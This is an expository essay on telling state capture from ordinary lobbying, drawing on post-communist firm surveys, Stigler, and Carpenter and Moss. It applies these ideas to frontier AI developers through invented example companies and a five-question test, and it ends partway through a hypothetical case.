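# Telling State Capture from Ordinary Lobbying in the Governance of Frontier AI

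## What state capture means and how it differs from lobbying

State capture occurs when a few powerful actors shape a country's laws, rules and institutions for their own benefit and to the public's detriment. Economists at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a public lender to the former communist countries, developed the idea around 2000. In the early 1990s, most advisers to those countries had worried about an overbearing state whose officials extorted bribes from businesses. By the end of the decade, the concern had shifted to the oligarchs, a few very rich businesspeople who seemed able to buy the laws they wanted. South Africa later set up a judicial commission to investigate state capture in its government, and researchers now apply the idea to rich democracies as well.

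State capture has also become a question about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they are lobbying over the wording of the first rules governments are writing for those models. Lobbying alone is not capture, since nearly every industry lobbies and a charge of capture that fits all of them is useless.

### Three relationships between firms and the state

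In *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) separated three relationships between firms and the state, whereas earlier studies tended to treat corruption as a single thing that a country had more or less of. In state capture, a firm makes illicit private payments to public officials to shape the laws, decrees or regulations they draft. In influence, a firm shapes the same kinds of rules without such payments. In administrative corruption, a firm pays officials to bend how they apply existing rules.

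Corvane, an invented phone company, operates in a country that is drafting its first telecommunications law. It wants the law to reserve mobile licences for companies with ten years' experience in the country, which only Corvane has. If Corvane pays the chair of the parliamentary committee, through a sham consulting contract, to insert that clause, that is state capture. If it pays nobody, but the government owns a third of its shares, its managers see the minister every week, and the ministry inserts the clause as a matter of course, that is influence. Once in force, the law also requires Corvane to build masts in remote villages. If Corvane doesn't build them and bribes the inspector to certify them anyway, that is administrative corruption.

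Capture and influence can produce the same clause, so reading the statute won't tell them apart. The size of a bribe doesn't identify capture either, because the distinction depends on whether the money shapes a rule or gets around an existing one. In *State Capture in Transition*, their 2018 submission to the South African commission, Hellman and Kaufmann point out that even a substantial bribe to a politician counts as administrative corruption if it buys a large firm an exemption from an existing regulation.

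The relationships also differ in who keeps the gains. Economists call these gains rent, meaning income that a firm earns from a privilege or protected position beyond what it could earn under competition. Corvane's rent is the extra it can charge because no rival may hold a licence. In *Capture al Estado, capture al día*, the Spanish translation of the same paper, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2001) reason that the firm and the corrupt officials share the rent under state capture, while the firm keeps most of it under influence. Under administrative corruption, the officials take most of it. They offer this only as a rough guide, since a single firm may well do all three at once.

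A captor firm is one that engages in state capture. In the post-communist countries, captor firms were often newcomers. The influential firms tended to be large, state-owned companies with connections inherited from the communist period, and new private firms without such connections paid officials for what those companies got for free. So the biggest company in a field is not necessarily the most likely captor.

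### From captured regulators to captured states

The idea of capture is older than the post-communist studies. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state has one resource that even its mightiest citizens lack, the power to coerce, and Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from it:

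- a direct subsidy;
- control over the entry of new rivals;
- rules that hold back substitutes or promote complementary goods (butter producers, in his example, want less margarine and more bread);
- price-fixing with the force of law behind it.

Industries often prefer other government favours to cash. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. By his figures, the industry would have been just as content with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer to refining. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

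Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses too little from an oil quota to justify the effort of finding out about it. The refiners, by contrast, have a strong reason to organise. In return for the quota, they give the political parties votes and resources, including campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers.

Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the label has stuck to his theory. It means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese also think some of his language exaggerates the power of business. Companies often fight costly regulation and lose, as they did over many of the consumer and environmental rules of the period. Within a few years of the article, the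 United States began to deregulate airlines and trucking, which was hard to reconcile with a theory that regulation exists to keep competitors out. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman amended the theory to say that a regulator faces demands from consumers as well as industry, and chooses the policy that brings it the most total political support.

Stigler found that in the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. He read this as a sign of the railroads' power over the rules. But his critics note that states with long rail hauls may have had sparse populations, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. A rule that benefits an industry may also benefit the public, so the industry's benefit doesn't by itself show which interest produced the rule.

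Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann built on this work and widened its scope. State capture covers the laws and institutions that shape the whole state, whereas regulatory capture concerned the rules for a particular industry. The survey behind their paper asked firms about six activities: the sale of parliamentary votes, the sale of presidential decrees, the sale of court decisions in criminal cases, the sale of court decisions in commercial cases, the mishandling of central bank funds, and illicit contributions to parties and election campaigns. Courts mostly apply rules instead of making them, but Hellman and colleagues included them because court decisions helped to form the law in countries whose legal systems were still developing. They reasoned in much the same way about central banks and the new financial systems.

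At the same time, Hellman and his co-authors limited "capture" to illicit payments and classed other means as influence, because they wanted a sharper line than Stigler's. Most of what Stigler described was lawful, and regulation can favour an industry without any corruption, for instance because the industry knows more than its regulator or organises better than the public.

Later writers have mostly dropped that restriction. Dávid-Barrett's *State capture and development* (2023) describes the oligarchs buying influence over policy with promises of favours as well as direct kickbacks. International IDEA's *State Capture* (2025), a guide from an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, defines capture as influence or control over state institutions so that they use public power for the captors' private interests, at the expense of the public interest. The definition does not mention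 bribes, and Hellman and Kaufmann themselves now accept that capture can be legal. The wider meaning is the useful one for rich democracies, but it requires another way to distinguish capture from ordinary politics, because illicit payment is no longer the test.

### What lobbying is for

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials to make, change or drop a rule. Much of its value comes from the information it gives officials. Those writing a telecommunications law need to know what a mast costs, how far its signal reaches and what happens to rural coverage if the licence fee doubles. Corvane's engineers know these things, and a parliament that refused to hear them would probably write a worse law.

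Lobbying also represents the people a rule affects, which elections do poorly. Elections are infrequent, cover hundreds of issues at once, and give the same single vote to someone whose livelihood depends on a rule and someone who has never heard of it. Stigler, a critic of industry favours, granted that persuasion and hiring skilled legislative representatives partly make up for this by giving people with a stake in a decision a more effective voice in it. This applies to a trade union or a patients' group as much as to a phone company.

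Rivals can lobby too. At a public hearing, Corvane may argue that experienced companies run more reliable networks. A would-be competitor can reply that the ten-year clause creates a monopoly, and a consumer group can present price figures from abroad. Hellman and Kaufmann regard this kind of contest as one of the best protections against capture, and call for "a truly competitive marketplace for political influence". The 2000 paper had already advised reformers to steer firms towards "more legitimate forms of influence", with economic competition, transparency and political accountability to keep them honest, and neither text calls for firms to stay out of politics.

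The strength of this defence depends on whether rivals take part, and Stigler's reasoning suggests they often will not. He thought the costs of politics effectively shut out the smallest industries, unless they had some special advantage. Members of the public who each lose only a few dollars also have little reason to hire anyone to speak for them. As a result, only one party may attend a hearing that is legally open to everyone. The quality of the information is also questionable, because Corvane's engineers will more readily offer figures that help Corvane.

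The opposite mistake is to treat every lobbying success as a loss to the public. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for assuming a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. A safety standard may be good even though a company lobbied for it and will profit from it. A finding of capture therefore requires evidence that the public was harmed as well as evidence that a firm gained.

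### Why the question arises for frontier AI

According to Hellman and Kaufmann, the post-communist countries were so exposed to state capture partly because they were redistributing property and rewriting the basic rules of their economies and politics at the same time. A firm that got its preferences into a founding law could hope to keep them there permanently, and the rents were sometimes enormous. Ismail (2025), in a review of research on the concept, likewise traces the problem to the writing of new laws during rapid privatisation, which let business elites shape the rules. Such advantages are hard to undo. In *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* (2001), Hellman and Kaufmann describe a vicious circle in which captor firms use their influence to block any reform that might remove their privileges.

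Frontier AI is a far smaller domain than a whole economy, but its basic rules are similarly unsettled. Governments are still deciding, or revising, who must test a model before its release, who pays when a model causes harm, and on what terms developers may train models on copyrighted work. In federal systems, they are also arguing over which level of government should decide.

The structure of the frontier AI industry adds to the risk of capture. According to the World Bank's *State Capture Analysis*, a 2021 guide for practitioners, capture occurs mainly where firms' success depends heavily on government action, as in markets with high barriers to entry and large, concentrated rents. Few companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, and many of the people who understand such models best work for those companies, so a government may have to ask a developer what its next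 model will be able to do. Hellman and colleagues note that one powerful monopoly could produce more capture than a larger group of weaker firms competing to buy off officials.

A licensing rule that newcomers cannot afford could protect the leading developers for years, which is the favour Stigler would have expected them to seek. But a developer can also gain when a rule is never written, because it avoids paying for testing or for harm. The public could be harmed either way, through higher prices and less competition in the first case and unsafe products in the second. A developer's support for regulation, or its opposition, is therefore weak evidence by itself about whether it is attempting capture.

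The comparison with the transition countries is limited because their governments were building parliaments, courts and central banks at the same time as they wrote the laws. The United States and the European Union are writing AI rules inside established institutions, with opposition parties, a free press and other rich industries that want a say, and Hellman and Kaufmann report much less capture where civil liberties were stronger. AI may be the harder case in one respect. The 2000 paper traced influence to a firm's size, its ownership ties to the state and its repeated dealings with officials, and mentioned unequal knowledge only in passing. For frontier developers, knowledge may matter more than any of those. All this explains why an attempt at capture could benefit a firm, but showing that anyone has made one takes evidence about particular rules and particular firms.

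The main frontier developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply computing power and have invested in developers, lobby on many of the same questions. These companies deal with legislatures, such as the US Congress, US state legislatures and the European Parliament, and with agencies that write or enforce detailed rules, such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission. They also deal with public institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and with trade ministries that control chip exports. Defence and intelligence agencies both buy from the companies and oversee them. Courts hear disputes over copyright and liability, and local authorities grant permits for data centres.

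## What surveys of firms in post-communist countries measured and found

Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann could separate capture from influence and administrative corruption because they had a survey designed to do so. The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development first ran this survey, the Business Environment and Enterprise Performance Survey, between June and August 1999. They asked managers in the former communist countries about their dealings with the state, whereas most earlier figures on corruption came from outside experts and foreign investors.

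In *State Capture Matters*, Kaufmann (2024) traces the surveys to his time as the World Bank's first head of mission in Ukraine. A senior official there offered him office space on condition that he deposit tens of thousands of dollars in a private account in Vienna. He and local colleagues began surveying firms in Ukraine and Russia about corruption, and compiled a list of going rates for permits, phone lines and loans.

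### The firms and the interviews

Published accounts of the 1999 survey differ on its size. *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture* (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000), which documents the method, gives about 3,000 firms in 20 countries, although the country totals in its table add up to 3,297. Hellman and colleagues based their capture results on 22 countries and 3,626 firms, which Hellman and Kaufmann round up to "nearly 4,000". The two added countries are Albania (163 firms) and Latvia (166), the only ones where the polling company A.C. Nielsen did not carry out the interviews. A later paper gives over 4,000 firms in 25 countries, probably because three more countries had joined the dataset by then.

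Most countries contributed between 125 and 150 firms. Russia contributed 552, and Poland and Ukraine just under 250 each. Interviewers picked firms at random from business directories or the Yellow Pages, then telephoned to check whether they fitted the quotas. For example, at least 15% of the firms in each country were meant to have fewer than 50 employees, and a fifth were meant to be state-owned.

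A trained local interviewer then visited each firm and asked an owner or senior manager more than 70 questions. Hellman and colleagues rejected postal forms, which people in the region associated with communist bureaucracy, and thought the telephone was a poor way to discuss bribes. The day after the interviews, staff phoned some managers to check whether their answers to key questions stayed the same.

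### The capture questions and the index

To measure how far capture reached, interviewers read managers a list of corrupt practices, including the six activities that count as capture, and asked to what extent each had "had an impact on your business". Managers could answer no impact, a minor impact, a significant impact or a very significant impact.

The two papers word the survey item on party finance differently. The capture study refers to illicit contributions, but the paper on the survey's method refers only to "contributions paid by private interests". If managers heard the second wording, some may have been reporting the effect of lawful donations.

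To identify captor firms, interviewers separately asked managers how often "firms like yours" now needed to make unofficial payments to influence the content of new laws, decrees or regulations. This wording let managers answer without admitting that their own firm made such payments. Hellman and colleagues classed a firm as a captor if its manager answered "sometimes" or more often. To identify influential firms, interviewers asked, without mentioning payments, how much influence the firm had over a proposed law or decree that would significantly affect it.

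The capture index uses only the question about impact. For each of the six activities, Hellman and colleagues took the share of a country's firms that reported a significant or very significant impact, and then averaged the six shares. Russia was a high-capture country and Hungary a low-capture one:

| Activity | Russia | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of parliamentary votes | 35% | 12% |
| Sale of presidential decrees | 32% | 7% |
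| Mishandling of central bank funds | 47% | 8% |
| Sale of decisions in criminal courts | 24% | 5% |
| Sale of decisions in commercial courts | 27% | 5% |
| Illicit party and campaign finance | 24% | 4% |
| Sum of the six | 189 | 41 |
| Capture index (sum divided by six, rounded) | 32 | 7 |

Scores ranged from 6 in Uzbekistan to 41 in Azerbaijan. Hellman and colleagues classified eleven countries as high capture and eleven as low capture, drawing the line between Albania at 16 and Romania at 21.

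The index measures firms' power over officials, so a low score did not always mean good government. Hungary, Estonia and Slovenia, which had gone furthest in opening their politics and economies, had low scores. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored just as low because the state still dominated politics and the economy, and private firms were too weak to capture it.

Captor firms made up 9% of firms on average, ranging from 2% in Belarus and Uzbekistan to 24% in Azerbaijan. In Russia, 9% of firms were captors, but 32% felt the effects of capture. In *Intervention, corruption and capture*, Hellman and Schankerman (2000) treat the concentration of influence in a few firms as part of the definition of capture. They reason that if many firms have a similar ability to influence the state, the results may do the economy little harm. In countries that scored high on their combined measure, economic reform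 went more slowly, and a given amount of reform improved governance less.

Total bribe spending would have been a poor measure of state capture. According to the survey's method paper, the average firm that paid bribes spent 22% of its bribe money on licences and permits and only 2.6% on influencing legislation.

### What captor firms gained and other firms lost

Hellman and colleagues compared the real growth of firms' sales over the previous three years:

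| Countries | Captor firms | Other firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capture | 31.1% | 8.3% | 11.1% |
| Low capture | 13.0% | 20.9% | 21.4% |

(The last figure is higher than the averages for both groups, presumably because it includes firms that did not answer the captor question.)

In high-capture countries, captor firms grew nearly four times as fast as other firms. In low-capture countries they grew more slowly than other firms, but the difference was within the margin of error.

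The pattern held after Hellman and colleagues controlled for each firm's country, size, sector, origin, market power and record of innovation. They estimated a captor's advantage in sales growth, in percentage points, as −23.2 plus 119.9 times the capture index written as a fraction. At Hungary's index of 0.07, a captor's sales grew about 15 percentage points less than a similar firm's, and at Russia's 0.32 they grew about 15 points more. The two grew equally at an index of about 0.19, close to the line between the two groups of countries, so captors gained an advantage in sales growth only where officials already sold laws widely.

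Even there, the captors expected their lead in sales to shrink, and they did not invest more than other firms once Hellman and colleagues controlled for the same factors. Influential firms, by contrast, grew faster across the whole sample and invested more. Firms that spent heavily on administrative bribes grew more slowly than those that spent little.

The harm to other firms appears in average growth across all firms, which was 11.1% in high-capture countries and 21.4% in low-capture ones. This gap matches the estimate in Hellman and colleagues' summary that a capture economy loses about ten percentage points of growth over three years across the whole enterprise sector. Adjusting for the kinds of firms in each country makes the loss a little smaller. The capture index averages about 30 in the high-capture group and 10 in the low-capture group, and their regression implies that this difference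 lowers growth by roughly eight points for a firm that is not itself a captor.

Hellman and colleagues think insecure property rights explain part of the loss. Managers rated their confidence that the legal system would uphold their contract and property rights, at the time of the interview and three years earlier. Captor firms started out less secure than influential ones, but in high-capture countries their security improved while other firms' security tended to get worse. An official who sells protection to one firm at a time has little reason to provide it to all firms, since that would end the bribes. Firms left without protection have more reason to buy it, and the number of captors grows.

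Azerbaijan doesn't fit this account well. It had the highest capture index, yet Hellman and Schankerman report that only about a quarter of its firms lacked confidence in their property rights, about the same share as in Estonia and Hungary. In Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan, nearly three-quarters of firms did.

### Newcomers against incumbents

The finding that captors were mostly newcomers comes from comparing firms' origins. Firms that had never belonged to the state were more likely than state-owned firms to pay for laws. Firms that could not turn to another official when one broke the rules were also more likely to do so. Among firms of the same origin, larger ones were more likely to be captors.

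In high-capture countries, 73% of captors also called anti-competitive practices a moderate or major obstacle, against 56% of influential firms and 51% of the rest. Captors were more likely to have recently opened a new plant, at 31% compared with 21% of firms that were neither captors nor influential. Hellman and colleagues therefore see capture as a way for new firms to compete. Of the 343 firms they count as captors or influential, only 21 reported both capture and influence.

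The choice of firms partly explains this finding. The sample contained mostly small and medium-sized firms, and state-owned companies were over-represented among the large ones, so it included few businesses of the kind oligarchs owned. Hellman and colleagues accept that they therefore undercounted large captor firms, and that some of the small new firms may have been offshoots that managers of big companies had set up to hide assets.

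If the finding applies to AI, the newer developers would deserve attention as well as the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which have dealt with governments for many years over competition, privacy and public contracts. The newer companies have more reason to spend heavily on politics because they are buying access that the older ones already have. A sudden rise in a young company's political spending could be a sign of weakness, while an established company might get the rule it wants and leave much less evidence. An observer who looked only at new money would miss the influential firms, which did at least as well as the captors in the survey.

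The parallel is loose, however. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in newer developers, so the two groups are partly allies. The nearest thing in AI to insecure property rights is uncertainty over copyright and liability, which affects old and new companies alike. Newness is also relative, because OpenAI and Anthropic are incumbents to a start-up that builds on their models. The survey findings also concern illicit payments, not lawful political spending.

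### Crony bias: comparing influence without asking about bribes

The banks repeated the survey in 2002 with nearly 6,500 firms in 27 countries, including Turkey. *The Inequality of Influence* (Hellman and Kaufmann, 2002) used a new question from this round. Interviewers asked managers how much influence various groups "actually had on recently enacted national laws, rules and regulations" that substantially affected their business. The groups included the firm itself, its competitors, its trade association, labour unions, organised crime, and individuals or firms with close personal ties to political leaders. Managers rated each from 0 (no impact) to 4 (decisive influence).

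Crony bias is the influence score a manager gives to people and firms with personal ties, minus the score the manager gives to their own trade association. If the manager of a small rival of Corvane, the invented phone company, gives well-connected firms a 3 and the trade association a 1, the crony bias is 2. A crony bias of zero means the manager thinks the two have equal influence, and a negative one means the manager thinks the association has more.

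About 44% of firms gave a positive score, nearly 40% gave zero and 16% gave a negative one. The score had little to do with a firm's size, ownership or sector. Managers resented conglomerates, foreign firms and friends of politicians, but mostly did not think their direct competitors had more influence than they did themselves.

Firms that perceived more crony bias had a lower opinion of the courts and were less likely to sue, even after controlling for whether they had been to court. They also appeared to hide more of their sales from the tax authorities and paid more bribes. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's own score was associated with bribes about 12% higher as a share of revenue, and the same increase in the country's average score with bribes nearly 15% higher for all its firms. Hellman and Kaufmann describe a spiral in which firms that distrust public institutions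 withhold cases and taxes from them, which leaves the institutions weak and easier for well-connected firms to capture.

This measure suits a rich democracy much better than the 1999 index because it does not mention payment and so can register legal influence.

The two measures do not always rank countries the same way. Poland was a low-capture country in 1999 but had by far the highest crony bias in 2002, while Azerbaijan had the highest capture index in 1999 and one of the lower crony-bias scores in 2002. Circumstances may have changed in three years. Managers under an authoritarian government may also expect little from their trade association and not see private cronies as the main problem, or they may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. Whatever the explanation, neither number should be used alone as a measure of capture.

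### How far to trust the results

All these figures rely on what managers chose to say. The capture index is less reliable than the captor question, as Hellman and colleagues concede, because managers were judging deals between other firms and officials that they had probably never seen. The two measures still correlate fairly well across countries (0.69, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Managers answering the captor question knew what their own firms had done, but some of the guilty will have denied it.

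Managers in some countries might also be more inclined to complain than managers in others. Hellman and colleagues checked this by comparing managers' complaints about telephones and exchange rates with the number of phone lines per person and actual swings in the currency. The objective figures accounted for 61% and 70% of the differences between countries, and only Armenia's managers seemed to complain more than conditions warranted. This is reassuring about complaints in general, but it is little guide to the accuracy of answers on capture, because any manager can hear a bad phone line, while only those involved see the sale of a parliamentary vote.

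It is harder to establish cause, because officials may have demanded money from firms that were already growing fast. Hellman and colleagues therefore predicted which firms would be captors from each firm's founding date and the security of its rights three years earlier, neither of which recent growth could have caused. The estimates hardly changed. However, the method requires that those two facts affect growth only through capture or influence. That is doubtful, because firms that can't enforce a contract may sell less as a direct result. Managers also rated the earlier security of their rights from memory, in the same interview.

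The ten-point loss is even weaker evidence because it comes from comparing countries that differed in many other ways. Russia's financial crisis of August 1998 fell within those three years and also hurt Ukraine and Moldova, and all three were high-capture countries. Managers in a slump may blame corruption for it, which would raise the index where growth was already low. Thousands of firms took part, but the index has only 22 values, one for each country.

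With only about 130 firms in a national sample, a reported share of 10% could easily be 5% or 15%, and Hungary's 4% of captors amounts to about six companies. This uncertainty matters little when comparing Russia with Hungary, which are far apart, but it does matter for Albania and Romania, which are close together on either side of the dividing line. The survey supports the broad contrast between groups of countries and the different profiles of captor and influential firms, but not a precise ranking. The loss of growth is best read as an association.

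### A survey of AI firms

A survey could put most of these questions to AI companies and their customers with little change. There are too few frontier developers to sample, so the respondents would be firms affected by their influence on policy, such as start-ups, smaller developers, and deployers (organisations that use the models in their work, such as banks and hospitals). Officials should answer a separate questionnaire, as they did in a parallel World Bank project on corruption within individual countries.

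| Who answers | Question | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups and smaller developers | From 0 to 4, how much influence did each of these have on a named AI rule: your firm, your trade association, each leading developer, people with personal ties to political leaders? | 2002 crony bias question |
| Start-ups and deployers | Has a rule, exemption or contract that favoured a particular developer had no impact, a minor impact or a significant impact on your business? | 1999 impact question |
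| Start-ups and deployers | When a new AI rule is proposed, do you rely on a trade association, on your own ties to officials or on something else? | 1999 lobbying question |
| All firms | If an official treats you unfairly, can you usually get fair treatment from another one? | 1999 question on access to officials |
| Officials | Whose comments changed the last AI rule you worked on, and which of their factual claims could your office check? | New |

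A survey could keep the question about unofficial payments, but a result near zero would mean little in a country where firms can pursue the same ends through lawful donations. Naming a particular rule matters more than it did in 2002. A manager asked about "AI policy" in general is likely to repeat what was in the newspapers, while one asked about a specific reporting duty may know who attended the hearings.

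Subtracting the trade association's score could mislead if the leading developers belong to the association or fund it. A start-up might then rate the association as powerful because the big companies run it, and the measured gap would be too small where the real gap was widest. Subtracting the start-up's own influence instead would avoid this problem. Hellman and Kaufmann made the same substitution with the 2002 data and got much the same results.

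A start-up that depends on a developer for its model, computing credits or next investment may not want to criticise that developer in a survey, even anonymously, while a competitor may exaggerate. To help detect such bias, researchers could include a few questions with checkable answers, such as the price a firm pays for access to a model, much as the 1999 team used telephone lines. They could also put the same questions to firms in another regulated industry, such as medical devices. Small firms in most industries probably believe that bigger ones have more influence over ministers, so a high score in AI would be informative only if it exceeded the score elsewhere. Asking the same firms before and after a rule passes would help show whether the rule changed their position or they already felt excluded.

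## Setting a test for capture when the influence is legal

A test based on illicit payment works only where firms have to break the law to shape it. In the United States, a frontier developer can lawfully hire lobbyists, fund research institutes and give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a political committee that may spend freely on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Suppose Corvane, the invented phone company, gives $20 million to a super PAC that helps re-elect the committee chair, who then inserts the clause reserving mobile licences for companies with ten years in the country. Phone users lose as much as they did when Corvane paid the chair through a sham consulting contract. Yet the definitions of 2000 count only the sham contract as capture and treat the election spending as influence.

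A search for bribes also tends to miss the most powerful firms. *Lobbying and Bribes*, a working paper based on survey answers from firms, found no correlation between a firm's political influence and the bribes it paid. Larger firms, older firms, state-owned firms and firms with fewer competitors had more influence and paid bribes less often.

### When captors can make their own conduct legal

Politicians decide what counts as bribery, and the firms that influence them may influence that decision too. Hellman and Kaufmann therefore call legality a "decision variable" of the elite in power, and give lobbying, campaign finance and financial regulation as examples. If firms helped write the law on political money, their compliance with it is very weak evidence against capture.

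Kaufmann and Vicente model this problem in *Legal Corruption* (2005). In the model, a country ends up in one of three situations, depending on its wealth and productivity, its equality, and how far the public can hold politicians to account. If nothing restrains the elite, corruption is illegal and undisguised. If the public could react, the elite has to deceive people and give its gains legal protection, so corruption becomes legal. If the public can't be deceived, there is no corruption. A fall in bribery may therefore mean only that firms have found lawful ways to get the same favours. In the version published in 2011, Kaufmann and Vicente tested the model on answers from 8,279 firms in 104 countries, and the results broadly fitted it.

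An earlier analysis of the same 2004 survey found that rich countries as a group did much worse on one kind of corruption, lawful influence, than on the other, bribery. The analysis, Kaufmann's *Corruption, Governance and Security* (2004), scored countries from 0 to 100 by the average share of firms satisfied on questions about lawful influence, such as political finance and the power of large firms over policy. Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore scored in the mid to high 70s. The United States scored 30, below Italy (35), Chile, Botswana and South Africa.

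These scores are old and record opinions. American managers may also hear more about political money because campaigns have to disclose much of it. In Kaufmann's 2024 index of 172 countries, capture is also relatively more common than conventional corruption in advanced economies. But that index includes conditions that may encourage capture, such as inequality, so it can't show that firms bought any particular law.

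Kaufmann's 2004 work defines legal corruption as the "privatization of public policy", in which vested interests remove a decision from democratic contest. This definition is more useful than a list of banned payments, but much less precise. In *Legal corruption?*, Dincer and Johnston accept that many scholars may find the term self-contradictory. They defend it because some lawful conduct abuses public trust and produces results widely regarded as unjust. If public opinion were the test, however, a firm could be classed as a captor simply because it was unpopular.

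A finding of lawful capture does not mean that the conduct should be a crime. *Corruption and Purity* (Rose-Ackerman, 2017) separates offences with a widely accepted bright line, such as electoral fraud, from ambiguous cases that need a more nuanced response. For lawful capture, that response might be to publish records of officials' meetings or rewrite the affected rule.

### The standard of proof in Carpenter and Moss

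A review of the main academic book on the subject, Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, describes capture as a "rather undisciplined political idea". The book's editors largely agree. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people blame capture for almost any regulatory failure without looking closely at the evidence. In their own definition, regulation is captured when it moves repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition covers legislatures as well as agencies, and it doesn't require a bribe. Anyone who alleges capture should provide three things:

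- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one clear enough for somebody else to show that it is wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

People who allege capture most often leave out what the industry did to bring it about. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that an observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

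Other accusers infer capture from who gained. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could equally have survived through inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing anything in American politics. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners will almost always find some.

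The Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters has been mistaken for capture. Later writers attributed it to the quiet influence of existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book, report that a closer study found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception.

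This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new trunk airline for decades, comes closest, but even there they find it hard to prove that the airlines acted deliberately. They accept that they may miss some real capture because they consider false alarms far more common. In AI the risk of missing real cases is probably higher, since most of the lobbying is recent and companies rarely publish their political strategies, so it would be unreasonable to wait for a confession. If a company asked for a particular clause and knew what it would do, that is evidence of both action and intent.

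### Five questions

The test below combines Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof with ideas from Kaufmann and his co-authors about who can compete for influence and how captors protect their gains. None of them set it out in this form.

1. Did the influence reach the making of rules? It must have changed or blocked a law, regulation, official standard or public institution. A single favour under an existing rule is a different problem, but an agency that stops enforcing a rule against a whole industry has in effect changed it.

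2. Was access exclusive or hidden? Signs include a draft that only one company saw, meetings that officials did not disclose, and campaign money whose source voters could not discover. This question draws on Kaufmann's point about democratic contest, and on Hellman and Kaufmann's argument that competition for influence protects against capture.

3. Do identifiable firms gain while others pay? The winners may be one company or a small industry. The losers may pay through higher prices, less competition or greater danger. An observer has to state an account of the public interest here, because otherwise any cost to anyone would count.

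4. Would the decision have differed without the influence? Officials may have acted on their own convictions, or under pressure from voters and other groups. Carpenter and Moss don't require industry to be the only cause, and a plausible case that it produced an appreciable part of the change is enough.

5. Did it weaken the means of reversing the decision? Every law is somewhat hard to repeal, so the answer is yes only if the decision did further damage, for instance by barring court review, taking powers from another authority or ending the disclosure that would reveal any harm. This question comes from Hellman and Kaufmann's account of captors who block reform.

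A finding of capture requires influence over a rule, a gain for identifiable firms that harms the public, and good reason to think that the influence changed the outcome. It also requires either closed access to the decision or damage to the means of reversing it. This last requirement makes the test stricter than Carpenter and Moss's definition, under which repeatedly winning harmful rules in open contests could still count as capture. It is included because rivals and voters who could take part in the contest, and can reopen it later, have an ordinary political remedy.

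If the evidence doesn't settle a question, the answer should remain "unknown". The answers to the five questions can't be added up into a score, because a clear answer about secrecy doesn't make up for a missing answer about cause. The questions also leave room for bias. An article in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists two obstacles to detecting capture: a lack of metrics and a lack of qualified auditors who could apply them without bias. Two observers can reach different verdicts, but they should be able to say which answer they disagree about.

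### One case on each side of the line

Suppose a country is drafting a law that requires outside safety tests before a developer releases a powerful model. Tavrin, an invented frontier developer, objects that the draft would require a full test for every minor weekly update. At a public hearing, it proposes testing only the updates that add significant abilities. A start-up supports the change, while a consumer group warns that Tavrin will call every update minor. The legislature accepts Tavrin's proposal but lets the regulator decide which updates are minor and orders a review after two years.

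Tavrin's influence was ordinary lobbying, even though it changed a law and will save Tavrin several million dollars a year. Its opponents could answer it in public, other developers save money too, and the testers have more time for the updates most likely to be dangerous. The regulator can tighten the rule if Tavrin abuses it. It would still be ordinary lobbying if the review found that the change had been a mistake.

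Now suppose the committee chair's office sends the draft to Tavrin alone. Tavrin's lawyers add an exemption for any model in a "product line" already on sale, which covers only Tavrin and one competitor. They also add a clause that stops the regulator from demanding safety records from exempt companies. Tavrin has lawfully paid for election advertising that helped the chair, and nobody has taken a bribe. Emails that come out later show that the chair's staff had meant to cover every powerful model, and that only Tavrin had asked for the exemption.

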